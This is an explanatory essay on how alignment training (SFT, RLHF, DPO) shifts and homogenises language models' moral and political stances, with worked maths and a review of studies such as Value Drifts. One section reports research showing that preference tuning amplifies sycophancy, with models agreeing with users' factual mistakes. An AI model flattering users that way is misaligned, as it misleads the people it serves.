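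According to the next footnote in the same paper, models trained with RLHF tend to spread probability less evenly over the options than pre-trained models do. More RLHF could therefore make a model more certain without changing which country its answers resemble most.

### Direction in newer models

Newer models show a clearer political shift. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed base and assistant versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on an ideological scale, using their answers to questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. With both the 2022 and the 2024 questions, all three base models landed near the political centre and all three assistants near strong Democrats. Falcon comes from Abu Dhabi and Qwen from China, so this is another case of models from outside the United States ending up near one part of American opinion.

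A model that answered at random would also score near the centre. To check for this, the study reversed the order of the options, and it excluded a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, whose answers depended entirely on the order. The other three base models chose the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time, so a preference for the first option doesn't fully explain their central position. But they may have answered some questions like a liberal and others like a conservative, which would average out to the centre without being a moderate view. The study found that the assistants' views were more coherent than the base models' and further left.

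Alignment can change a model's moral answers without teaching it new moral ideas. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the activations of matched base models and assistants from seven families. It found that the base models already represented all five moral concerns it looked for as separate directions in their activations. Alignment training then strengthened these representations in some families and compressed them in others. A base model trained on both sermons and divorce memoirs can presumably produce either view of divorce, and alignment affects which one it gives when the prompt doesn't specify a speaker.

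*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) shows in a controlled experiment that training can easily push a model's answers in either direction. The experiment used everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six scales, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward one end and another toward the other, then tested both on questions not used in training. They did this with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4.

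With supervised fine-tuning, all three models chose the side they were trained toward on nearly every test question, well before finishing one pass through the training data. This worked for both ends of all six scales, even when a model had initially leaned the other way. The effect also carried over to free-form answers and to questions about work and family, two subjects the researchers had left out of training.

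The same methods could make a model collectivist or individualist, so the liberal lean of released assistants probably comes from the material developers train them on rather than from the methods. *Value Drifts* (2025) investigates this by following models' stances through each stage of training.

Dierking and colleagues also found that, before training, the models could answer from either side when told to. As training went on, the models increasingly gave the trained side's answer even when explicitly told to take the other side. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the view they were supposed to adopt. If the same happened with questions about divorce, an assistant asked to explain a Catholic objection might explain it poorly.

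Every training example in this experiment pushed the same way, which is much more extreme than commercial training, and at least one of the models, GPT-4.1 mini, was already an assistant at the start. The speed of the change is therefore a poor guide to what happens in an ordinary assistant. However, the effects appeared again on a smaller set of Pew questions where the majorities of two demographic groups disagreed.

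### Less varied answers

Models' answers vary less after alignment on several kinds of measurement. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) had models answer World Values Survey questions in place of respondents from different countries, and compared the spread of their answers with the spread among real respondents. In one comparison, it tested Tülu 3, an openly released assistant built on Llama 3.1 70B, at successive stages of training. SFT removed about half of the spread but raised the model's accuracy in matching people's answers by less than one percentage point. Preference tuning then restored a little of the spread.

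On this study's scale, a score of 1 means a model's answers vary as much as people's. SFT reduced the model's score by 0.63. If that was about half the base model's score, the score fell from about 1.3 to about 0.6, so the model's answers varied more than people's before SFT and less afterward.

Free-form text shows the same pattern. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) generated 16 replies to each prompt with 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. On average across 15 tasks, the finished Instruct model, which answers directly, kept 34% of the base model's diversity. The Think model, which reasons step by step before it answers, kept 38%. On PRISM, one of the tasks, which tests whether models represent different values on contested topics, the Think model kept 22%.

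Wording and structure also affect the similarity score, so replies that score as similar may express different stances. Karouzos and colleagues therefore ran a second test with a classifier that detects contradictions between texts. On PRISM, the Think model's replies still contradicted one another fairly often, though the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected different points of view or incoherence. The Instruct model's replies contradicted one another less, which suggests that its stances had become more uniform along with its phrasing.

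Alignment also makes answers more uniform on questions unrelated to morality. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) took 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and drew ten answers to each from both the base and assistant versions of Qwen3 14B. All ten answers were alike on 1.0% of questions for the base version and 28.5% for the assistant. The study grouped answers by the word pairs they shared, so two answers with the same meaning but different wording could count as different, and the base model's answers may have been less varied than they appear. Uniform answers to a factual question can be an improvement if they are correct. The question about divorce has no agreed correct answer, so uniform answers to it give one contested view and leave out the others.

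A model that concentrates its answers on a few options matches people better when they agree than when they disagree. *SimBench* (2025), which tests how well models simulate human answers, found that base models tend to be more accurate than instruction-tuned models on questions where people disagree, and less accurate where people agree.

The base models' advantage on divisive questions doesn't prove that they understand the division, because a model could get a similar advantage by splitting its probability evenly among the three answers. On Pew's divorce question, an even split would put 12% of the model's probability in the wrong place for the United States and 39% for India, where a large majority chose "morally unacceptable". Putting all the probability on the most popular answer would misplace 55% for the United States and 28% for India.

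### Judging real disputes

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, EACL 2026) also compares models with people, using 1,618 real moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers had a model reword the posts, partly so that other models wouldn't recognise them from their training data. They then asked each of ten assistants for a verdict and a reason, repeating each dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts on it. If 60% of the human verdicts and 90% of a model's verdicts were that someone's behaviour was acceptable, the gap between the model and people was 30 percentage points.

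The GPT models had the smallest average gap, at about 25 points, followed by the Claude models at 28. All the models had small gaps when nearly all commenters agreed, but the gaps grew as opinion became more divided. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models' gap was about 34 points. That is roughly the gap a model would have if commenters split evenly and its own verdicts split 84 to 16. A model that always gave the same verdict would have a gap of 50 points.

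The size of the gap also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable word. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 29 points at temperature 1 and 41 at temperature 0. An application that runs the model at a low temperature therefore loses some of the variety in the model's distribution of answers.

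The models' reasons varied even less than their verdicts. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned into 60 categories. The ten most common made up 81.6% of models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People brought up some values more often than models did, including communication and child welfare, which matter in many divorces. An assistant that relies so heavily on autonomy could easily treat divorce as purely the user's decision.

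Dozens of people will mention more values than a single system, so some of this difference would exist even if the model were as thoughtful as any one commenter. The commenters also came from one English-language forum and don't represent any country. Because all ten models were finished assistants, the study can't show that alignment caused the gap. *SimBench* supports alignment as the cause, since it found the same weakness on divisive questions in instruction-tuned models and the reverse pattern in base models.

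The assistants could still produce more varied judgements when Russo and colleagues gave them sets of values drawn from the commenters' own reasons. The average gap fell to 8 points, from 22 for a pool of all the models. On 300 new dilemmas, it fell from 24 to 11. Similarly, Dierking and colleagues found at the beginning of their experiment that the models leaned one way by default but could take either side on request. Ordinary alignment may narrow what an assistant says by default more than what it can say when asked.

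### The divorce question itself

No study appears to have published both a base model's answer to Pew's divorce question and the answer of the assistant made from that model. Ryan and colleagues probably tested the question, since their 245 questions include one about drinking alcohol from the same Pew list. But they reported only averages over all the questions.

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) used Pew's 2013 survey results on divorce and seven other behaviours. It compared the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "In Jordan, getting a divorce is ethical" with the probability of the same sentence ending in "unethical", then correlated the results with the surveys. Across all eight behaviours, the correlation was 0.57 for Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned model, and −0.60 for Llama 2 70B.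 But Llama 3.3 70B, which was also instruction-tuned, scored −0.04, about what chance would produce. These are different models rather than two stages of one model, so assistant training is only one of many possible reasons for the differences.

The study's sentences also describe what a country thinks, whereas Pew asks respondents what they personally believe. Mohammadi and colleagues scored "acceptable" as 1, "unacceptable" as −1 and "not a moral issue" as 0, the same value they gave to refusals and "don't know". Their scoring therefore treats the most common American answer about divorce, "not a moral issue", like a non-response.

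The closest published evidence on divorce is one assistant's answer about sex between unmarried adults, where it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. There was no base model for comparison. This result and the political results suggest that an assistant would rarely call divorce unacceptable, and the studies of concentration suggest that it would be more certain of its answer than its base model. None of this evidence indicates whether the remaining probability would go to "morally acceptable", "not a moral issue" or, if the list included it, "depends on the situation".

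## How can training turn a mild preference into a near-certain answer?

Preference tuning may partly explain why assistants' answers vary so little, because it can make a model almost always give an answer that its raters only mildly favour. The standard method converts raters' choices into rewards, then multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A 60/40 split among raters can therefore become a 98/2 split in the model's answers.

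### From choices to rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for predicting the winner of a comparison. Suppose a rater reads two replies to the same prompt, and the replies have rewards r₁ and r₂. The probability that the rater prefers the first is

P(first beats second) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where exp(r) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. If p is the share of raters who prefer the first reply, solving for the difference gives

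r₁ − r₂ = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds, and ln is the natural logarithm. If 60% of raters prefer a reply that calls divorce acceptable over one that calls it unacceptable, the odds are 1.5 and the difference in reward is ln(1.5), or about 0.405.

Developers fit the reward model by finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. As more raters judge the same two replies, the fitted difference between their rewards approaches 0.405. If each pair has only one rating, every pair looks unanimous, and the reward model can learn the 60/40 split only by generalising across similar pairs.

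### Reward minus a penalty

The next step trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*, training looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the distribution of replies from the model in training, π_ref is the reference model's distribution, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, this time with natural logarithms. The number β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and is also supposed to preserve variety.

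With only two possible replies, a few lines of algebra give the solution. Let q be the probability that the trained model gives to the first reply, and q₀ the probability that the reference model gives to it. The quantity to maximise is then

q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₂ − β·[q·ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

At the maximum, a tiny change in q makes no difference, so the derivative is zero:

r₁ − r₂ = β·[ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(q₀/(1 − q₀))]

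Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives

q/(1 − q) = q₀/(1 − q₀) · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward difference divided by β. For any number of replies, the same reasoning leads to

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π*(y|x) is the best model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, r(x, y) is the reward of that reply, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

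Under the Bradley-Terry model, the factor exp((r₁ − r₂)/β) equals the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a version of this result and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The raters' odds are therefore typically raised to a power between 10 and 100, which can turn a mild preference into a near-certain answer.

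### The example in numbers

At β = 1, a model that starts evenly split ends with odds of 1.5, or 60/40, the same split as the raters. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7, which is roughly 98/2. The table shows how often the tuned model would answer "acceptable" from four starting points when 60% of raters prefer that answer.

| Reference model says "acceptable" | Tuned, β = 1 | Tuned, β = 0.5 | Tuned, β = 0.1 |
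|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

A strong penalty preserves the reference model's leaning. If the reference model says "acceptable" only 20% of the time, a model tuned at β = 1 still says "unacceptable" in nearly three-quarters of its answers, even though most raters prefer "acceptable". At β = 0.1, the tuned model mostly says "acceptable", but it would still mostly say "unacceptable" if the reference model said "acceptable" only 1% of the time. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that the tuned model matches the raters only if β is 1 and the reference model is evenly split. They sampled pairs of replies from Llama 2 7B and found that the reference model often gave nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one reply,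 possibly because longer replies are much less probable than short ones.

Removing the penalty would be worse. Xiao and colleagues note that a model that only maximised reward would always give the answer that 51% of raters preferred. Even with a penalty of β = 0.01, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would turn a 51/49 split among raters into about 98/2.

The same calculation works for Pew's three options. Suppose the raters hold the views Pew found among Americans in 2025 (45% "not a moral issue", 31% "acceptable" and 23% "unacceptable") and choose between any two options in proportion to those shares. If the model starts out equally likely to give each answer and β = 0.1, after tuning it would answer "not a moral issue" 97.5% of the time, "acceptable" 2.3% and "unacceptable" 0.1%. With raters who hold the views of Indians, the same procedure would produce a model that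 answered "unacceptable" more than 99.999% of the time. Neither model's answers would show that its raters disagreed.

For the same reason, a reward model's scores can look more moderate than the assistant they produce. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) converts a reward model's scores for survey options into an answer distribution by dividing each option's exp(reward) by the total. This equals the distribution of a model tuned at β = 1 that started evenly split between the options, so a model tuned at β = 0.1 would be much more one-sided. With the penalty, the result of training depends on the size of the reward gap as well as the ranking, so Elle's claim that reward models with the same preference rankings lead to the same trained model is true only without the penalty. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.405 moves an evenly split model to 98% for the preferred answer, while a difference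 of 0.04 moves it to only 60%.

Papers define β differently. Dierking and colleagues multiply the penalty by 1/β, so a large β means a weak penalty. All values here follow the convention of Rafailov and colleagues, in which a small β means a weak penalty.

### The same target without a reward model

DPO removes the separate reward model but keeps the target. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the formula for the best model and solve it for the reward:

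r(x, y) = β·ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·ln Z(x)

A reply's reward is thus β times the logarithm of how much more probable tuning has made it, plus a term that is the same for every reply to the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, that last term cancels. What remains is a prediction of the raters' choices that contains only the two language models. Training then minimises

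−ln σ( β·ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β·ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

averaged over the preference data. Here y_w is the chosen reply, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns a difference in reward into a probability. The loss falls as the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round have the most influence.

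In the divorce example, the loss is lowest when β times the change in log odds equals 0.405. At β = 0.1, the log odds must rise by 4.05, which multiplies the odds by 57.7. DPO therefore produces the same 98/2 split.

### What happens when raters disagree

A 60/40 split can arise in two ways. Every rater might be torn and choose "acceptable" 60% of the time, or 60% of raters might always choose it and 40% never. The reward model gets the same pooled data either way, because the data don't show who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information, such as a rater's identity, that affects the raters' choices but isn't given to the reward model.

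If the disagreement is only noise, amplification is useful. When 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a sum, developers want the model to give that answer nearly every time, not 60% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that a model should be able to recognize a misconception held by half of people without repeating it in half of its answers. Slocum and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote that removes random error. But the formula also treats the 40% view on divorce as an error, even though the people who hold it have not misread the question.

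The make-up of the rater pool therefore matters a great deal. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) shows that a single reward model fitted to several groups reproduces the average of their preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Suppose 80% of one group prefer "acceptable" and only 20% of another do. Raters choose "acceptable" in 47% of comparisons if the first group supplies 45% of the ratings, and in 53% if it supplies 55%. With β = 0.1 and a model that initially gives each answer half the time, that change in recruitment would raise the tuned model's share of "acceptable" answers from 23% to 77%.

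Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two possible replies, the fitted rewards rank them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the others, on average. This rule can favour a compromise that is the first choice of few people. In the following invented example, "depends" stands for a reply that says everything depends on the couple.

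| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | acceptable | depends | unacceptable |
| 40% | unacceptable | depends | acceptable |
| 15% | depends | acceptable | unacceptable |

Raters prefer "depends" to "acceptable" in 55% of comparisons and to "unacceptable" in 60%, so "depends" gets the highest reward, although only 15% of raters like it best. If raters compare every pair equally often and the model starts out giving all three answers equally often, tuning at β = 0.1 leads it to answer "depends" about 79% of the time, "acceptable" about 20% and "unacceptable" less than 1%.

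Comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training would teach the assistant to leave the grant out, even though the few who need it would lose a great deal. The researchers prove that no method can always recover people's average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Advice on divorce could go wrong in the same way if most raters were mildly bored by a paragraph on religious annulment that mattered enormously to a few.

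### How style can move a moral answer

Tuning can change a model's answer to a moral question even if raters never judge the question itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a condition that applies to any trait a reply can have. Tuning makes the trait more common exactly when, among the reference model's replies, those with the trait have a higher average exp(r/β) than those without it, whatever the reason for the difference.

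Suppose raters care only about warmth and prefer a warm reply to a curt one 60% of the time. The reference model calls divorce acceptable in half of its replies. Of those, 70% are warm, compared with 30% of the replies that call it unacceptable. Tuning at β = 0.1 makes warm replies 57.7 times more likely relative to curt ones, which raises the share of "acceptable" replies from 50% to 69%. That share can't exceed 70%, however small β is, because 30% of the warm replies call divorce unacceptable. How much rewarding a style can shift a moral view therefore depends on how strongly the two are correlated in the reference model's replies.

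Hedging has no such limit, because a hedged reply is a kind of answer. If 60% of raters prefer "only you can decide" to a direct verdict because it seems more polite, the full amplification applies, and a model that was evenly split between the two would hedge 98% of the time after training at β = 0.1. This may be one reason the assistant that Durmus and colleagues tested favoured "depends on the situation", although nobody has traced that answer to the assistant's training data.

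A preference for agreeable replies, by contrast, favours whichever side the user is on. A model tuned this way might reassure a woman who wants to leave her husband and also agree with a man who thinks she would be wrong to go. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models for this preference with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

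The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on the prompts where agreement earned a higher reward and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The tendency to agree could be stronger on questions about divorce, because raters can't check those replies against the truth as they can with factual ones, but the experiment didn't test moral questions.

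Under this formula, for a given difference in average exp(r/β) between replies with and without a trait, the shift in the trait's frequency is proportional to the reference model's share of replies with the trait times its share without it. This product is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always answers the same way. Answers to contested moral questions, on which a model can readily argue either side, are therefore easier to move than answers to settled ones.

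### How closely real training follows the formula

The 98/2 figures describe the endpoint of ideal training, which real training doesn't reach. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, whereas developers have finite datasets and often stop early. Xiao and colleagues argue that early stopping reduces the distortion but can't remove it, because training still moves the model toward the same endpoint.

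Imperfect training can also make a model narrower than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark a reply as valid or invalid. The ideal model would give every kind of valid reply, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. With a small β, training then favours the achievable model with the highest share of valid replies, even if it gives only a few kinds.

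The worked examples also assume that raters compare the replies "acceptable" and "unacceptable". Raters usually compare whole paragraphs, and few preference datasets contain lettered survey options, so any effect on a multiple-choice answer has to carry over from other text. The paragraphs may also hardly differ in their view of divorce. *Value Drifts* found that chosen and rejected replies in standard datasets mostly took similar stances. If so, the reward difference between stances is close to zero, and training has little to amplify.

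Dierking and colleagues did train directly on the options, and they varied the penalty. In their DPO runs, they always marked the same side as preferred. In some RLHF runs, they introduced disagreement by reversing the preference on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. With both methods, a weaker penalty made it harder to get the model to take the other side on request, as the formula suggests.

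Ordinary preference tuning reduces variety in practice. Slocum and colleagues tuned a version of Mistral 7B with DPO and asked it for 100 short stories about a doctor and a close relative. The doctor often had the same name, though raters presumably had no strong opinion about the name. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much each stage of training contributed to the loss of diversity in Olmo 3 7B. The table gives the average change over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

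| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think model | −62 | −4 | +4 |
| Instruct model | −38 | −23 | −5 |

DPO removed nearly a quarter of the original diversity from the Instruct model but very little from the Think model, which had already lost most of it. The largest loss in both came from SFT, which has no β and no reward to amplify. SFT teaches a model to copy the proportions in its examples, so if 60% of the example replies to a question call divorce acceptable, a model that fits them perfectly will do so 60% of the time. But the Think model's examples came from only two models, both already trained as assistants. If those models had become nearly certain through their own preference tuning, a new model could learn the same certainty by imitating them.

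## Do the shifts come from the training data?

Training data can explain much of the shift in a model's stances. *Value Drifts*, the most direct test so far, measured the stances of small open models throughout supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The example replies used in supervised fine-tuning usually changed those stances more than the preference data did. Preference data produced very large changes only when the researchers built pairs of replies that took opposite sides, and ordinary preference datasets contain few such pairs.

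### Following a stance through training

The researchers took their questions from PRISM, a dataset for which people in 75 countries wrote prompts to language models. They started with 8,100 prompts on subjects where values matter, then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to reword them as questions and remove those that didn't raise a value-based issue with several perspectives. The final set has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics. These include abortion, immigration, religion and the death penalty. The topic closest to divorce is family and relationship values.

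At each checkpoint, the model wrote five replies to every question. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each reply was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities. The labels describe a reply's stance on the topic, so answering "no" to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as supporting immigration. The researchers checked 100 labels by hand and had Gemini 2.5 Pro label 25,000 replies. It agreed with GPT-4o 93% of the time.

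Two models can assign the same label even when it fits poorly. "Neutral" covers both a refusal to answer and a careful account of each side, which are very different responses for someone asking about her marriage. On the family topic, the researchers define "support" as approving of diverse and non-traditional relationships and "oppose" as favouring traditional families. But their prompt to GPT-4o names the topic only as "family and relationship values", so GPT-4o could easily label a defence of lifelong marriage as "support".

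### What models learned from example replies

The study used four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. It trained two copies of each with SFT, one on WildChat and the other on Alpaca, which are both public datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 examples written by people. Developers typically use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, with no particular moral view in mind.

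The table shows how SFT changed the stances of Llama 3 3B on five topics, in percentage points.

| Topic | WildChat: support | WildChat: neutral | WildChat: oppose | Alpaca: support | Alpaca: neutral | Alpaca: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −30 | +73 | −43 | +15 | +10 | −25 |
| Religion | −28 | +46 | −18 | +9 | −3 | −6 |
| Immigration | −12 | +38 | −26 | +15 | +1 | −15 |
| Family | −18 | +29 | −10 | 0 | +2 | −3 |
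| Climate action | −3 | +25 | −21 | +10 | 0 | −10 |

Training on WildChat made all four models more neutral on all 11 topics. On immigration, Llama 3 3B was already close to its most neutral point 9% of the way through training. That seems to be the first saved checkpoint, so the change may have happened even sooner. Training on Alpaca had a smaller and less consistent effect. It raised support for immigration by 15 points in Llama 3 3B but by only one point in Qwen 3 4B.

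These results match what the datasets contain. The researchers had a model classify the training examples that touched on the 11 topics. It labeled 72% of the WildChat examples neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples that the researchers examined more closely, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. The replies in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to give opinions. Much of the neutrality that Llama and Qwen picked up was therefore probably GPT-3.5's habit of declining.

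This neutrality can be shallow. In one published example, the question was whether schools may teach children about different gender identities. The base version of Llama 3 8B answered "Yes, of course", argued the case at length and invited readers to reply in the comments, as a blog post would. After SFT on WildChat, its answer began with a disclaimer that it had no personal opinions. The answer still favoured the same side, stating that schools have a responsibility to provide an inclusive environment, which includes teaching about gender identities.

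The datasets also differ in size, with about 256,000 training examples from WildChat and 47,000 from Alpaca. That might help explain why WildChat had the larger effect, but it doesn't explain why one dataset made models more neutral and the other more supportive.

### What ordinary preference data added

The researchers next tuned these models on two widely used preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using about 61,000 pairs of replies from each. They compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for training a language model against a reward model, and simple preference optimization (SimPO), which works like DPO but without a reference model.

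The next table gives the percentage-point changes after tuning on UltraFeedback. The starting model appears to be Llama 3 3B after SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +5 | −5 | +1 |
| Abortion | DPO | +7 | −13 | +6 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +11 | −10 | 0 |
| Immigration | PPO | +11 | −10 | 0 |
| Immigration | DPO | +2 | −12 | +10 |
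| Immigration | SimPO | +18 | −17 | −1 |
| Climate action | PPO | +20 | −18 | −1 |
| Climate action | DPO | +1 | −10 | +10 |
| Climate action | SimPO | +27 | −24 | −3 |

*Value Drifts* describes these changes as minimal and reports similar trends for HH-RLHF. The description is fair for abortion, where preference tuning reversed at most 13 of the 73 points of neutrality that SFT had added, but not for climate action, where SimPO removed 24 of the 25 points. SimPO also raised support for climate action by 27 points, more than the 10 points that Alpaca had added to the same base model. So SFT has the larger effect when the examples are as one-sided as WildChat's refusals, but not in every case.

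Preference tuning made the model less neutral in all nine rows, possibly because it discouraged refusals. UltraFeedback rates replies on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following, and a refusal is likely to score badly on at least two of these. Training would then discourage refusals even without rewarding a position on climate policy, and the model's stance would depend on what it tends to say when it answers. The study didn't test this explanation.

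### The value gap

The researchers attribute the small changes to a small value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected replies in a pair usually take nearly the same stance. If both replies to a question about divorce say that only the user can decide, a model can't learn a view on divorce from the annotator's choice between them.

To measure the gap, the researchers estimated the probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition for each reply and calculated the distance between the two sets. If the chosen reply has 70%, 20% and 10% and the rejected reply has 60%, 30% and 10%, the distance is

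√(0.1² + (−0.1)² + 0²) ≈ 0.14

The distance between two replies that take opposite sides with complete certainty is √2, or about 1.41. In both datasets, the distance was very small for most pairs. Many pairs differed only in style or tone.

This measure ignores direction, which limits what it can explain. A dataset could contain a thousand pairs in which the chosen reply defends divorce and a thousand in which the chosen reply condemns it. The gaps would be large, but they would not push the model consistently towards either view. Small gaps that always favour the same side could move a model further, because preference tuning can amplify a mild but consistent preference. To predict a shift on divorce, researchers would need to know how much more, on average, the chosen replies support divorce than the rejected ones do.

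### When the replies take opposite sides

To find out whether the data or the methods limited the changes, the researchers built a dataset with a large value gap. They selected 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the 11 topics. For each prompt, the model Qwen2.5 72B wrote one reply supporting the position in question and one opposing it. The researchers then trained models on two versions of the dataset, one with the supporting replies marked as chosen and the other with every label reversed.

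The table shows how far Llama 3 3B, after SFT on WildChat, moved toward the chosen side. Each cell gives, in percentage points, the rise in support when the supporting replies were labeled as chosen, then the rise in opposition when the labels were reversed.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −1 / +1 | +84 / +90 | +43 / 0 |
| Immigration | 0 / +8 | +53 / +46 | +15 / +2 |
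| Climate action | +5 / +4 | +44 / +57 | +24 / +2 |
| Death penalty | 0 / +14 | +30 / +81 | −1 / −1 |
| Family | 0 / +4 | +21 / +20 | +1 / +1 |

Preference tuning can change a model's stance when the data contain a clear contrast. Models trained with DPO from the same base model, SFT data and prompts either mostly supported abortion or almost always opposed it, depending only on which replies were labeled "chosen". The dataset averaged about 860 pairs per topic, which is small for preference tuning.

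The researchers conclude that DPO strengthens stances a model already tends to take and only partly shifts it toward others. Qwen 3 4B fits this pattern on immigration, where support rose by 56 points in one version and opposition rose by 16 in the other. Llama 3 3B often doesn't fit it, since it moved further toward opposition than toward support on abortion, climate action and the death penalty.

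The family results seem to confirm the problem with the labels. When the chosen replies favoured traditional families, DPO raised opposition by 20 points and support by 18. GPT-4o may have counted some of the new replies as support for "family and relationship values" because they defended traditional marriage. If so, the study understates how far the training moved the model on the topic closest to divorce.

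### Are the differences due to the methods?

*Value Drifts* concludes that the choice of method affects a model's values even when the preference data stay the same. But the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model, was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. The researchers followed recommended settings for each method, so the comparison may reflect ordinary practice, but it can't show how much of DPO's larger effect comes from the method itself.

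The theory also gives a reason for caution. PPO and DPO should lead to the same ideal model if they use the same data and the same penalty for moving away from the reference model. PPO used a weaker penalty here (0.05, against 0.1 for DPO), so in theory it should have moved the model further. It barely moved the model, so either training stopped well short of the ideal or the reward model hadn't learned to score the two sides very differently.

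PPO also had much larger effects on models that had gone through SFT on Alpaca. When the opposing replies were the chosen ones, opposition rose by 35 points on abortion, 37 on immigration and 54 on economic and social policy. The paper reports identical changes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen 3 4B, which is probably a copying error, so it is unclear which model the figures describe. If they are right for either one, the claim that PPO preserves what a model learned in SFT holds for the WildChat models but not in general.

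The researchers attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty, but the penalty can't easily explain the difference between the WildChat and Alpaca models. Another possible explanation is that PPO learns only from replies the model writes during training. A model that has learned to decline rarely writes an opinionated reply, so the reward model has few to reward. DPO doesn't have this problem because its dataset includes opinionated replies written by another model.

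The study also reports that under DPO, a smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model, led to less change. In theory, a smaller β should allow more change, and the study reports that pattern for PPO. The evidence for the DPO result is a graph covering three topics, without printed figures. The paper explains the result by saying that a smaller β keeps the model closer to the reference model, which reverses the usual role of β. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

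### Whose preferences are in the data?

The judgements in preference data can come from people or from other models, though the data is often described as a record of human values. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, people chose between replies based on helpfulness and harmlessness. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the replies. A model that becomes less neutral after training on UltraFeedback has therefore learned from GPT-4's judgements, which GPT-4's own alignment training had already shaped.

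PRISM collected ratings from people in many countries, but most were fluent English speakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe. *Value Drifts* used PRISM only for its test questions. PRISM's ratings can also serve as training data, and because they include the rater's country, researchers can test whether a model picks up opinions common in its raters' countries.

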